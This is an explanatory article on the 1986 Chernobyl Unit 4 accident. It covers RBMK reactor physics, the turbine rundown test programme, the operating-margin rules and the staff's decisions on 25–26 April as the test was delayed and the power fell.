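# Chernobyl's 1986 turbine test and the abandonment of operating limits under time and production pressure

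## How does an RBMK reactor work?

Early on 26 April 1986, explosions destroyed the Unit 4 reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, about 110 km north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of its emergency power supply. According to World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the explosions killed two workers, acute radiation syndrome killed 28 more people within weeks, and some 350,000 people had to leave their homes. People cite the accident in discussions of procedures under pressure because the test ran late, and the staff then went ahead at far lower power than their written programme specified and with less than the permitted safety margin. The British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers suggests that the test might have passed without incident had it not slipped from the day shift to the night shift. Whether a delay of a few hours could matter that much depends on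 the physics of the reactor.

### The chain reaction and β

A power reactor uses heat from nuclear fission to boil water. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the core, and water, metal or other materials absorb others. If, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the chain reaction and the power hold steady.

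The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before it. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far k is from 1. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity is zero whenever power is steady, whether at 1% or 100% of full power.

Nearly all the new neutrons appear at the instant of fission. A few arrive late because they come from fragments that have to decay first. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) sorts the delayed neutrons of uranium-235 into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. Together they make up 0.65% of all the new neutrons, a share called β (beta).

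The 0.65% of neutrons that are released late set the pace of the whole reaction. A prompt neutron, one released without a delay, may last only 60 millionths of a second before something absorbs it. Averaged over all the neutrons, the delay is about 0.08 seconds, more than a thousand times as long, which makes the reaction slow enough for motors and people to keep up with.

An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training text gives the example of a reactor with no delayed neutrons, a neutron lifetime l of 60 microseconds and a reactivity ρ of 0.012. Its power grows as e^(ρt/l), which here is e^(200t), with t in seconds. Power rises about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million times in a tenth of a second, though real fuel would disintegrate long before that. Neutrons live longer in a graphite reactor than in this example, so without delayed neutrons the power at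 Chernobyl would rise more slowly, but still much too fast for any control rod there to stop it.

A rise in power is manageable only while reactivity stays below β. Prompt neutrons alone multiply by k(1 − β) in each generation. While that product is below one, the prompt chain dies out, and the reaction can continue only as fast as delayed neutrons appear. The product reaches one when k = 1/(1 − β), which corresponds to a reactivity of ρ = β. From that point the reactor is "prompt critical", meaning that prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction and the delayed neutrons no longer limit its pace. Nuclear engineers therefore often measure reactivity in units of β. An operator can still stop the brisk rise in power at half a β, but slightly more than one β is an accident.

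The delayed neutron fraction, β, varies between cores. The DOE handbook lists a value of only about 0.2% for plutonium-239, which builds up in uranium fuel as it burns, so a core with well-used fuel has a smaller margin below prompt criticality than a fresh one.

### Graphite, channels and boiling water

Fission releases fast neutrons, which are poor at splitting uranium-235. Most reactors therefore need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In most Western plants, the cooling water is also the moderator. The RBMK, whose Russian initials stand for "high-power channel reactor", uses graphite to slow the neutrons and ordinary water to carry off the heat. According to World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactor uses this combination.

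The core is a cylinder of graphite blocks, 7 m high and 11.8 m across, with vertical channels through it. At Unit 4, 1660 of these channels held uranium fuel. Each was a zirconium alloy tube, 80 mm wide, with its own water supply. These dimensions come from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. Because the channels were separate, staff could change the fuel in one while the reactor kept running.

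Water enters each channel from below at about 270 °C, under a pressure of about 70 atmospheres. It begins to boil on the way up and leaves the top as a mixture of steam and water. Pipes carry the mixture to large horizontal tanks called steam drums, where the steam separates and flows to two turbines. After passing through the turbines, the steam condenses and returns to the drums as cooler "feedwater". There it mixes with the hot water that never boiled, and the main circulation pumps send the water back to the bottom of the core. The plant has two such loops, each cooling half of the reactor. Each loop has two drums and four pumps, with three pumps normally running and one on standby. At full power the core produces 3200 MW(th), or megawatts of heat, which the turbines turn into about 1000 MW of electricity.

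The feedwater also keeps the water at the pumps below its boiling point. At low power, the reactor makes little steam and gets little feedwater back, so the water entering the core is hotter and may start to boil almost immediately.

Unit 4 had separate compartments around different parts of the cooling circuit to hold in the steam from a burst pipe, rather than a single strong building around the reactor. The compartment around the core could withstand the steam from about two channels bursting at once. If more burst together, the IAEA explains, the pressure would lift the heavy plate on top of the core and sever the remaining channels.

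Another 211 channels held the control rods. The rods contain boron, which absorbs neutrons, so lowering a rod reduces reactivity and raising it increases reactivity. Twenty-four short rods entered the core from below to even out the power between top and bottom, and the others entered from above. Nominally, some rods were for automatic control, some for manual control by the operators and some for emergencies. The Shteynberg commission, a Soviet inquiry whose report the IAEA printed with its own, considered this division notional. All the rods took about the same time to enter the core, and the staff could easily switch a rod between emergency and manual use.

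### A core that behaves like several

In a small core, a disturbance on one side quickly affects the other. An RBMK core is so large that the chain reaction in one region is only loosely connected to the reaction in distant ones, and the IAEA compares controlling it to running several independent reactors in the same space. The core is 7 m high, but according to the Shteynberg commission's report, a layer between 0.7 and 2 m high, depending on the state of the core, was enough to sustain a chain reaction by itself.

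The operators therefore had to monitor how power was distributed in the core as well as its total. Above 10% of full power, or 320 MW(th), detectors inside the core fed an automatic system that kept power balanced between regions. Below that level this system did not work, and the operators had to rely mainly on detectors at the sides of the core. These were all at mid-height, so they could not show whether power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. The commission wrote that an operator at low power had to work "blindly", relying more on experience and intuition than on instruments. The IAEA adds that the job could require up to 1000 manipulations an hour.

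### Why steam can raise the power

Reactor engineers call steam bubbles in the cooling water "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the coolant's steam fraction. It can be positive or negative, depending on whether the water was mainly absorbing neutrons or slowing them before it boiled.

Where water is the moderator, boiling removes the very material that slows the neutrons. Fewer slow neutrons means fewer fissions, and the power drops. The coefficient is negative. PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes this as the design principle of American-style plants: if they lose their coolant, the chain reaction stops of its own accord. (The fuel goes on giving off heat from radioactive decay, so such a plant can still melt. It will not run away.)

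In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and it continues to do so when the cooling water boils. Mercier (2021) points out that with so much graphite present, the water does almost nothing to slow neutrons, but its absorption of them still matters. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. Those that the water would have absorbed can instead split uranium, so reactivity rises, power rises with it, and the extra heat makes more steam.

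Other effects oppose this loop, so it does not have to run away. For example, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. The power coefficient is the sum of all the effects of a change in power. Its fast part, which acts at once, stayed negative in an RBMK under normal operating conditions but was positive at the time of the accident.

The effect of boiling on an RBMK's reactivity depends on the state of the core. A new reactor starts with about 240 extra absorbers in place of some of its fuel, and in that condition boiling lowers reactivity. As the fuel burns, the staff remove the absorbers, and the void coefficient, which measures how steam affects reactivity, changes from negative to positive. With well-used fuel, turning all the water to steam could add reactivity equal to four to five times β, the delayed neutron fraction. Boiling also adds more reactivity when most of the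 control rods are out of the core, because water then accounts for more of the remaining absorption and losing it frees more neutrons.

### Xenon, and counting rods

Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than almost any other substance. It disappears either by decaying, also over several hours, or by capturing a neutron and becoming xenon-136, which absorbs few neutrons. At steady power, the iodine produces new xenon-135 as fast as the old disappears.

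Reducing the power upsets this balance. Fewer neutrons are available to destroy the xenon, while iodine left over from the earlier, higher power keeps producing it. Xenon accumulates for several hours and lowers reactivity, an effect called xenon poisoning. To hold the power steady, an operator has to withdraw control rods, and to withdraw more of them as long as the xenon keeps building up. The xenon eventually clears, but not soon enough for someone who needs the reactor that night.

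In a core this big, xenon also builds up unevenly. A region where the power dips accumulates more xenon and dips further, while other regions produce more power, and some hours later the pattern can reverse. Mercier simulated 40 hours of operation with an automatic controller that moved only the rods from above. For the first 17 hours the power was higher in the lower part of the core. It then shifted to the upper part, and the swings became violent. The average neutron level ranged from 58% to 140% of its starting value, although the controller was meant to keep it constant. Using the rods from below as well made the core steadier. The model is one-dimensional and uses a control rule that Mercier devised for the simulation, so its percentages do not reconstruct what happened in Unit 4, but RBMK operators had to counter the same tendency by hand.

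Each control rod that operators withdraw to compensate for xenon leaves one fewer in reserve. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) measures that reserve. It is the reactivity that would be added if all the rods were withdrawn from the core, expressed as the equivalent number of fully inserted standard rods. A low ORM means that nearly all the rods are already withdrawn.

Partly inserted rods count as fractions. In the Shteynberg commission's example, about 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 m, amount to an ORM of about 30, so each counts as about 0.3 of a rod, although 1.4 m is only a fifth of the core's height. A rod's absorption depends on how many neutrons there are around it, so the fraction changes with the distribution of power. At 0.3 per partly inserted rod, a core with 10 rods fully in and 40 lowered 1.4 m would have an ORM of 10 + 12 = 22, the same as a core with 22 rods fully in and all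 the others fully out.

These two cores would respond very differently in an emergency. In the first, the tips of 40 absorbers are already deep enough to absorb many neutrons, so a small movement downwards begins to cut the power. In the second, the inserted rods can go no further, and the withdrawn ones start from the edge of the core, where the first part of their travel does little to reduce the power and, with the rods fitted at Chernobyl, could increase it. The IAEA concluded that the staff of Unit 4 apparently thought a sufficient ORM made the reactor safe regardless of the positions of individual rods, and called this "far from true".

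The operators had been taught that the operating reactivity margin (ORM) mattered because they needed enough rods in the core to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that a falling ORM also made the void coefficient more positive. A long spell at reduced power could therefore do damage indirectly, because xenon forced the rods out and having fewer rods in the core made it more sensitive to steam. A computer about 50 m from the control desk calculated the ORM, taking 10 to 15 minutes for each round of measurements, and the operators had no dial in front of them that showed it.

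### The people in the control room

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, supervised the test and was the senior officer that night. Aleksandr Akimov ran the unit as shift chief. Leonid Toptunov, the senior reactor control engineer, operated the control rods. He was 25 and had held the post for about two months. Boris Stolyarchuk managed the pumps and feedwater, and Igor Kirshenbaum managed the turbines. Gennady Metlenko represented Dontechenergo, an outside firm involved in the electrical work. Yuri Tregub, the previous shift chief, stayed on after handing over to Akimov at midnight.

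Akimov and Toptunov both died of radiation sickness within three weeks, before any of the official reports appeared. Dyatlov survived, served four years in prison and then, in *How it was* (1991), attributed the accident entirely to design faults and argued that the blame placed on the operators was unfair. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the IAEA's revised account a year later also gave the reactor's design much more weight than its 1986 account had.

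## What was the turbine test, and what limits applied to it?

The test that Dyatlov supervised was meant to prove a safety feature that Unit 4 should already have had. A nuclear plant runs its pumps on electricity from its own generators or from the grid. If both fail, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. Malík puts the wait at about a minute in *Chernobyl*, a set of slides on the accident. The website Chernobyl Gallery gives 60 to 75 seconds before a diesel generator could deliver the 5.5 MW that a main pump needed. During that time the pumps would have no power, but the fuel would still need cooling.

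A large turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply ends, and the generator on its shaft produces electricity as it slows. Engineers call this the rundown. Calculations suggested that it might drive the pumps for 45 seconds, which would cover most of the gap. (The Los Angeles Times' *Turbine Tests Blamed for Nuclear Fire*, from July 1986, quotes a Soviet spokesman who spoke of "40 to 45 minutes". He almost certainly meant seconds.)

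According to Dyatlov's account in the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International, the designers had in mind an accident in which a large pipe burst and the plant also lost its connection to the grid. This was the "design basis accident", the worst one that the safety systems had to handle. The emergency core cooling system had three fast subsystems for it. Two used compressed gas to drive water into the core, and the third used the feedwater pumps, running on electricity from the slowing turbine. Three slower subsystems would follow once the diesel generators were running. If the rundown did not work, the third fast subsystem would have no power in the accident it was designed for.

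*Prelude*, on the blog Chernobyl Critical, adds that the plant had already solved the problem of a power cut with no burst pipe, because heavy counterweights kept the main circulation pumps turning for several minutes. However, the original proposal covered the main pumps as well as the feedwater pumps.

### Ten years without a result

The RBMK's chief design engineer proposed the rundown scheme in 1976, and it became part of the design. Safety reports then relied on it, although nobody had yet shown that it worked. The report for the second stage of the Smolensk plant, for example, lists feedwater pumps powered by the slowing turbine among the defences against a burst pipe.

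The first attempt was made in 1982 on Chernobyl's Unit 3. The participants included Dontechenergo, the outside firm, and representatives of Gidroproekt, the institute responsible for the plant's overall design. The generator could not supply current of the required quality for long enough. A generator's voltage depends on how fast it turns and on the strength of its magnetic field, which a regulator controls. As the turbine slows, the regulator has to strengthen the field to maintain the voltage, and the existing regulator did not do this well enough.

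Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a rundown test of its own. The Shteynberg commission considered that a plant should complete such tests, at several power levels, before it starts commercial operation. By the night of the test in April 1986, the unit had officially passed that stage and had run for more than two years with an unproven safety subsystem.

Further tests with a modified regulator followed in 1984 and 1985. The commission gives no result for either, and other accounts of the 1985 testing disagree. According to a later review in Nuclear Engineering International, the voltage fell too quickly, and engineers then developed two new regulator designs to try in 1986. Chernobyl Critical describes a test on Unit 4 in November 1985 that the staff believed had succeeded, although the oscilloscope had recorded nothing. Unless these were separate tests, it is hard to see how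 both accounts can be right, since the first depends on readings that were not recorded in the second. Dyatlov wrote only that earlier results had been unsatisfactory and that the equipment needed finishing touches.

The load on the turbine had also grown. The 1982 and 1984 programmes connected one main pump on each side of the reactor to the slowing turbine, while those of 1985 and 1986 connected two on each side. The programmes of 1984, 1985 and 1986 all disconnected the emergency cooling. The main new element in 1986 was therefore the voltage regulation, and the staff had some reason to think of the test as a repeat.

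Chernobyl Critical also claims that the other RBMK plants dropped the rundown from their regulations and never tried to make it work, while auditors at Chernobyl repeatedly pointed out that the result was missing. This is weak evidence because the source is a blog. If the claim is true, the managers at Chernobyl ran the test because they took a safety requirement more seriously than their colleagues at other plants did.

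### What the programme prescribed

According to the same blog, Metlenko of Dontechenergo wrote the 1986 programme in consultation with Dyatlov. The clauses cited by the Shteynberg commission, together with later accounts, give its main steps.

The staff first had to lower the reactor to 700–1000 MW(th), or 22% to 31% of full power. At that level one of the unit's two turbines could take all the steam, so they could stop turbine 7 and use turbine 8 for the test. Accounts differ on how binding the lower figure was. Malík reports Dyatlov's view that only the maximum was mandatory, while the IAEA treats the level as prescribed and regards a test at 200 MW(th) as a departure from the procedure.

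Clause 2.15 required the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling by closing hand-operated valves on its three subsystems. This was to prevent a false accident signal used in the test from triggering the system and forcing cold water into a hot reactor. By Malík's figures, closing a single valve took about 45 minutes, and closing them all took several hours. Reopening them presumably took at least as long, so the control room could not restore this protection quickly.

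Clause 2.12 required the staff to start the standby main circulation pump on each side as well as the usual three, making eight in total, "to cool down the reactor during the test". Four would draw power from turbine 8 and slow down with it. The other four would run on the station's ordinary supply and keep water moving after the turbine had run down.

This was a sensible precaution against losing flow, but it sent more water than usual through the reactor at low power. In a normal startup or shutdown, operators use fewer pumps at low power and throttle each one below its usual 8000 m³ an hour. Eight pumps throttled to 7000 m³ an hour still move 56,000, about 17% more than the 48,000 that six pumps move at the usual rate. The high flow at low power meant that the core held little steam and that the water entered it only slightly below boiling point. The Shteynberg commission linked both conditions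 directly to the scale of the accident.

The rundown itself needed only a few actions:

1. Switch on a special oscilloscope to record the electrical output of turbine 8 and the behaviour of some of the equipment it supplied.
2. Close the valves that admit steam to turbine 8, so that it begins to slow.
3. As the valves close, press a button, installed for the occasion, that imitates the signal of a design basis accident. The signal starts a diesel generator, which takes on load in steps, and connects the turbine's new rundown equipment.

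The recordings would then show whether the voltage held up long enough. None of this required the staff to experiment on the chain reaction, and Dyatlov insisted the test needed no special operating conditions. For instance, running four pumps on a side was common after repairs, and the plant's instructions allowed it.

A second job on the same turbine complicated the plan. Specialists from the turbine factory in Kharkov had come with a mobile laboratory to measure how turbine 8 vibrated as it slowed without an electrical load. Chernobyl Critical argues that this measurement needed low reactor power and so conflicted with the rundown test. Dyatlov remembered a plan to take the load off the generator and leave the reactor's power unchanged. He called this technically "not very good" but said the staff had to accept it. The rundown programme did not provide for the vibration test.

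Dyatlov conceded that the programme's section on safety measures "did look blank", but he argued that the necessary measures were listed among the preparations and that the staff had already carried them out. The Shteynberg commission judged the safety measures inadequate by later standards. However, it found nothing wrong with the basic idea of the test, and thought that the programme and the plant's other instructions together gave a sufficient basis for running it safely.

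Dyatlov's answer covers only a test that goes to plan. A safety section is the natural place to say when staff should stop a test that goes wrong halfway, and who may change the conditions if they cannot reach the prescribed power. The IAEA later wrote that a test should stop at that point until any proposed change has gone through an assessment process agreed beforehand.

### Who had to approve it

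The plant's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, had authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling, as the plant's rules on switching protection systems allowed. Nobody outside the plant's management appears to have reviewed the programme for nuclear safety. The plant treated the test as an electrical one, and Soviet officials still played it down afterwards. A spokesman quoted by the Los Angeles Times called it "a purely technical experiment, nothing special about it", though he admitted that the staff had run it without the necessary precautions.

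Two Soviet inquiries published in 1991 rejected the classification of the test as electrical, pointing out that it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protection systems. They were the Shteynberg commission and the Abagyan group, a working group of experts from the reactor's design and research institutes, whose report the IAEA also printed.

Accounts differed on what the rules required. According to the Shteynberg commission, a test like this should have gone to Gidroproekt, the reactor's chief design engineer, the Kurchatov Institute as scientific manager, and the state regulator. But the national safety regulations then in force did not require the plant's managers to consult any of them.

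The Abagyan group cited a different document, the plant's own Operating Procedures for Units 3 and 4. Under these procedures, management had to clear certain test programmes and modifications with the designers and the scientific manager, and get approval from Soyuzatomenergo, which ran the country's nuclear plants. Any change with implications for nuclear safety also had to go to the regulator.

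Both inquiries can be right, since national regulations may leave out something that a plant's procedures require. It is less clear whether the plant's rule covered the rundown test. Part of the rule concerns assemblies, sensors, absorbers and similar devices for use inside the reactor, but the new equipment was on a generator. The rule's wording about nuclear safety fits the test better, because the test took the emergency cooling out of service and put half the main pumps on a failing supply. The Abagyan group quoted the rule immediately after rejecting the description of the test as electrical, which suggests it thought the rule applied, but it did not call the lack of clearance a violation.

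Because the test was classed as electrical, the people who wrote its programme had no reason to show it to a reactor physicist. The Shteynberg commission attributed the accident to their ignorance of how an RBMK would behave in the planned conditions, rather than to the programme itself. Outside reviewers might have supplied that knowledge if they had shared what they knew. The IAEA was more confident, and wrote that better safety analysis combined with independent, formal approval of changes would have done much to avert the accident.

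### The standing limits

The plant's ordinary limits still applied under the test programme. Most of them concerned the operating reactivity margin (ORM), the amount of control-rod absorption still in the core.

| Subject | Situation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | Steady running at full power | At least 26 to 30 rods |
| ORM | Below 26 rods | Continue only with the chief engineer's permission |
| ORM | Down to 15 rods | Shut the reactor down immediately |
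| ORM required for a restart after a short shutdown | Earlier power 80–100% | 50 rods |
| ORM required for a restart after a short shutdown | Earlier power 50–80% | 45 rods |
| ORM required for a restart after a short shutdown | Earlier power below 50% | 30 rods |
| ORM during such a restart | Down to 15 rods and still falling | Insert all the rods and wait for the xenon to decay |
| Flow through each main pump | Feedwater below 500 tonnes an hour | At most 6500 to 7000 m³ an hour |
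| Number of main pumps running | Any power | No limit |
| Reactor power | Normal operation | No minimum |

The restart figures rose with the reactor's earlier power because running at higher power builds up more xenon. The restart rule defined a short shutdown as a reduction to zero power without cooling the circuit. The procedures did not specify whether "power" meant the neutron signal or the heat output, so after a deep drop in power the staff could disagree about whether the rule applied.

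The limit on pump flow guarded against cavitation, in which water close to boiling turns to steam inside a pump and the pump can no longer move it effectively. The danger is greatest when little cool feedwater is returning from the turbines. The Shteynberg commission put the feedwater flow at about 240 tonnes an hour for a reactor power of 200 MW(th). If feedwater flow rises in proportion to power, a reactor at 700 MW(th) would receive over 800 tonnes an hour, well above the 500 below which the limit applied. The eight pumps therefore came under the limit at 200 MW(th) but would not have done so at the prescribed power.

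The designers had never raised the need for a minimum power, though its absence seems odd in hindsight. The procedures even required operators to reduce power to between 200 and 300 MW(th), enough for the unit's own needs, after certain disturbances on the grid, and they set no time limit on running at the lowest controllable level. The figure of 700 MW(th) therefore came only from the test programme, and nothing in the standing rules showed that it was more than a convenience for the test.

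### Why the ORM did not look like a safety limit

The documents around the rule did not make it seem like a safety limit, even though it ordered an immediate shutdown. According to Dyatlov, the 26-rod and 15-rod limits entered the regulations after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. The section of the Operating Procedures that contained them also called for a yearly review of the rules for keeping the power distribution steady, which fits what the operators had been taught about the ORM. The ORM was not on the procedures' list of important quantities that operators had to control at every power level.

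Unit 4 was undergoing a planned shutdown on 25 April, and the section on planned shutdowns did not require operators to monitor or maintain the ORM. It required them to lower the power to 160 MW(th) with the automatic regulators, then either continue with the automatic system or press the AZ-5 button, which sent the emergency and manual rods into the core. A design document for the plant's next two units set the absolute minimum at 10 rods instead of 15 and allowed the chief engineer to authorise operation below the normal minimum for up to three days. The Shteynberg commission concluded that these rules had not been written as a limit whose violation could lead to an accident.

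After the accident, Soviet experts tied the ORM to the reactor's ability to shut down. Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) gave 30 rods as the generally accepted value in *The Accident at the Chernobyl AES and Its Consequences*, the report that the Soviet delegation took to the IAEA that August. They wrote that with this margin, an emergency shutdown would remove reactivity at a rate of one β per second, enough to counter the effects that could raise it. The operators' instructions had not linked the ORM to shutdown, although a low ORM could seriously weaken an emergency shutdown.

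### Finding out the number

The distant computer, SKALA, calculated the ORM with a program called PRIZMA, and the results reached the operator as a printed map of the core. The IAEA gives 10 to 15 minutes for this process, but not every source agrees. According to the Shteynberg commission, the system calculated the main reactor parameters every 5 minutes and, before the accident, recalculated the ORM every 15 minutes. Dyatlov said a single measurement took about five minutes and called the device "completely useless" when conditions in the reactor were changing.

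An operator who did not want to wait could try to calculate the ORM by hand. He had to read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for the instrument's uneven scale, and add up the results, all while controlling the reactor. The Shteynberg commission thought it unreasonable to expect staff to treat such a number as something they could directly control.

Even a careful calculation of the ORM depended on assumptions about where in the core the power was concentrated. Analysts later calculated the ORM from data the computer had stored shortly before the explosion. They obtained 1.9 rods with the program's standard power profile and 6 to 8 with the real one. Both values are far below the limit of 15, so this uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that the reactor was below the limit that night. But when the ORM was close to 15, an operator could have been on either side of the limit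 without knowing.

The national rules required a warning signal when a quantity approached the level that would trigger the emergency system, but the designers had set no such level for the ORM and had provided no alarm or automatic shutdown for it. The operators had to request the figure, wait for it, judge whether to trust it and then, if necessary, stop the reactor themselves. The Operating Procedures did not tell them what to do if the calculation was unreliable or the program failed.

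## What happened on 25 and 26 April, and what did the delay change?

The staff of Unit 4 began lowering the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April and pressed the AZ-5 button to shut it down just over 24 hours later. Only a few ORM values survive from the hours in between, because the operators had to request the ORM from a computer. The table follows the two Soviet chronologies that the IAEA printed with its 1992 report.

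| Time | Event | Power, MW(th) | ORM, rods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Power reduction starts | 3200 | 31 |
| 03:47 | Reactor reaches half power | 1600 | |
| 07:10 | Computer leaves some rods out of the ORM | about 1500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Kiev grid controller asks for a postponement | about 1500 | |
| 15:20 | Staff wait at half power | about 1500 | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | Power reduction resumes | about 1600 | 26 |
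| 26 April, 00:05 | Reduction continues | 720 | |
| 00:28 | Power collapses during a change of regulator | 500, then about 30 | |
| About 01:00 | Operators steady the power | 200 | |
| 01:03 and 01:07 | Seventh and eighth main pumps start | 200 | |
| 01:22:30 | Computer stores the state of the reactor | 200 | 6 to 8, calculated only afterwards |
| 01:23:04 | Steam valves to turbine 8 close and the test begins | 200 | |
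| 01:23:40 | AZ-5 button pressed | 200 | |

The English text of the IAEA's report has some misprinted times. One list puts the ORM at 15 rods or less from "approximately 13:00 on 26 April" until the accident, but the correct time is 01:00, since the accident happened almost 12 hours before 13:00. Another passage gives 01:22:46 as the time the first pair of test pumps lost power, which is before the test began. It also places this six seconds after the AZ-5 button was pressed, so the time must be 01:23:46, as in the tables.

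### Nine hours at half power

By about 03:00 on 25 April, with the reactor near 2000 MW(th), the ORM had fallen below 26 rods, and the staff needed permission from Fomin, the chief engineer, to continue. It is unclear whether he gave it. The blog Chernobyl Critical suggests that the staff may have assumed they had it, because every power reduction lowered the ORM.

At 07:10 the computer gave an ORM of 13.2 rods, and the rules required immediate shutdown at 15. But the program had left out 12 automatic control rods, as the reactor operator noted in his log. Adding them at only 0.15 each would have brought the total to 15. At 0.3 each, the value in the commission's example of partly inserted rods, it would have been about 17. Malík puts it at about 18. Dyatlov maintained in Nuclear Engineering International that the missing rods guaranteed at least 15. The Shteynberg commission knew about the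 fault but still concluded that the reactor had run below 15 from about 07:00 to 13:30.

The staff could have shut the reactor down, or added up the rods by hand to settle the question, but they carried on. Igor Kazachkov, whose day shift took over at 08:00, later told the writer Yuri Shcherbak that they had never shut a reactor down over the number of rods. "We frequently had fewer rods inserted than required, but nothing happened," he said.

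Kazachkov expected the test to begin at about 14:15. At 14:00 the supervisor of the whole station telephoned to say it was postponed. Kazachkov remembered the reason as a breakdown at another power plant, while Dyatlov wrote that another plant was late in starting up. Either way, the grid needed Unit 4's electricity, and the staff could not lower the power until the controller in Kiev agreed.

They could still have reconnected the emergency cooling, which they had just disconnected for the test, but they left it disconnected. Yuri Tregub, who relieved Kazachkov at 16:00, said he would not have reopened the valves, because he would only have had to close them all again for the test. The IAEA found that the disconnection had no effect on the accident but took it as a sign of poor safety culture. It wrote that the reactor ran at half power without this protection for about 11 hours, but by its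 own tables the half-power running after 14:00 lasted just over nine. Eleven hours is roughly the time from the disconnection to the accident.

### Past the prescribed power

The controller gave permission at about 23:00. When Akimov's shift took over at midnight, the reactor was at 760 MW(th) with an ORM of 24. No later moment that night was as good for the test, because the power was within the programme's range of 700 to 1000 MW(th) and the ORM was well above 15. The staff could have held the power there while they finished their preparations, but it kept falling, to 720 MW(th) at 00:05 and about 500 by 00:28.

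It is still unclear who decided this. Chernobyl Critical's *Part 2* collects the testimony from Dyatlov's 1987 trial. Tregub said that Dyatlov wanted 200 MW(th) and that Akimov, holding the programme, objected. But Tregub heard no order and inferred the disagreement from Akimov's face and gestures. He was also lucky to avoid prosecution himself. According to Malík, Boris Rogozhkin, the station shift supervisor, also said that the order came from Dyatlov, but Rogozhkin was a defendant too, and Dyatlov blamed him in turn.

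A. Kryat, who headed the plant's nuclear physics laboratory, testified that an early draft of the schedule called for 200 to 300 MW(th). He said he had told Dyatlov at a meeting that this was too low, because the ORM would shrink and the computer program would work poorly. If he remembered correctly, the idea of going to 200 MW(th) predated that night's difficulties. The vibration measurement also gave Dyatlov a possible reason to want the lower power. Dyatlov insisted that he had learned of the reduction below 760 MW(th) only after his arrest.

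### Why did the power collapse at 00:28?

As the power fell towards the level where the detectors inside the core became unusable, the operator had to transfer control from the local automatic regulator to a global one, which used the detectors at the sides. A regulator compares the measured power with a target, the set point, and moves its rods to close the gap. It does not switch to automatic operation if the gap is too large.

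The Shteynberg commission reconstructed the collapse from Toptunov's log and the computer's record of signals:

1. The local regulator switched off for an unknown reason, perhaps because of a disturbance in the feedwater flow or steam pressure.
2. One global regulator took over, found the power below the set point, and withdrew its rods until they could go no further.
3. The other global regulator should then have stepped in, but the gap between the measured power and its set point was too large.
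4. With no regulator working and xenon still building up, the power sank. Toptunov probably lowered the set point at 2% a second until it was close enough to the actual power for a regulator to engage again.

Elsewhere in its report, the commission wrote that Toptunov had not eliminated the imbalance fast enough. Both passages could be true, because a fault could have started the fall and a slow response could have let it continue. The IAEA had blamed operator error in 1986, but in 1992 it wrote that there had apparently been no operator error "as such". World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* leaves open whether Toptunov failed to give the signal to hold the power or the system failed to respond to it.

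Dyatlov always defended Toptunov. He said that any operator could lose power when changing regulators and that the regulator Toptunov switched to was faulty. Chernobyl Critical's *Part 3* attributes the power collapse to automatic rods moving into the core, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's reconstruction, in which the rods moved out.

The surviving data cannot settle the matter because the program that logged the signals did not record power or reactivity and tracked only nine of the 211 control rods. Even the depth of the fall is uncertain. One instrument showed about 30 MW(th) and another showed zero for about five minutes, but neither was reliable at such low power. Some people argue that the reactor never went below 100 MW(th), because the turbine kept running.

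### The choice after the collapse

Akimov and Toptunov had only minutes to decide, because xenon was now building up faster. If they regarded the reactor as shut down, they had to insert the rods and wait a day or more for the xenon to decay, because the rules for a quick restart required an ORM of at least 30 rods and they had had 24 at midnight. If they regarded the event as a partial reduction in power, they could raise the power again immediately. The later dispute over whether they broke the rules depends partly on which of these it was. In either case, they could have abandoned the test, as the unit was about to shut down for maintenance anyway.

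According to Chernobyl Critical, the Leningrad plant had the same type of reactor but a stricter rule, which barred operators from restoring power after an unexpected fall below 50%.

Nobody in the control room is reliably reported to have suggested stopping. Tregub recalled that the fall in power "didn't worry me at all" and that he thought it was fixable. Dyatlov wrote that he returned to the room at 00:35 to find the power at 50 to 70 MW(th) and the operators already raising it. He approved, and said he would have ordered it himself had he been there. Several witnesses placed him in the room during the fall, though one remembered him being absent at some point. Either way, he accepted responsibility for the decision to raise the power.

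In a well-known version of the story, Toptunov refuses to raise the power and Dyatlov threatens him until he gives in. Chernobyl Critical traces its popularity to a book by Grigori Medvedev that gives no source for the story. Tregub and Sergei Gazin, a turbine engineer, both said they heard no raised voices and saw no disagreement about raising the power. The prosecutors wanted to convict Dyatlov and had access to all the interrogations, so the fact that they did not use the story at his trial is good evidence against it.

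Raising the power was difficult. Tregub said he stood beside Toptunov and pointed out which rods Toptunov could still withdraw, because he was taking too many from two quarters of the core. Mikhail Elshin, who was also watching, remembered Tregub operating the controls himself.

Akimov then proposed stopping at 200 MW(th) rather than continuing to 700, and Dyatlov agreed. Dyatlov explained in Nuclear Engineering International that 200 was enough for the test. According to the IAEA, the staff could not get back to 700 and changed the test on the spot to suit the reactor's condition. Both explanations may be true, since people struggling to reach 200 would have found it a more attractive target.

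Ending the test at this point might not have saved the reactor. The staff would have had to shut it down, probably with the AZ-5 button, and with so many rods withdrawn, pressing the button could itself raise the power. The Shteynberg commission thought that the staff could not have used the emergency system after 00:30 without damaging the core, but said that further studies would have to confirm this. Dyatlov wrote that the reactor would have exploded whenever anyone pressed the button.

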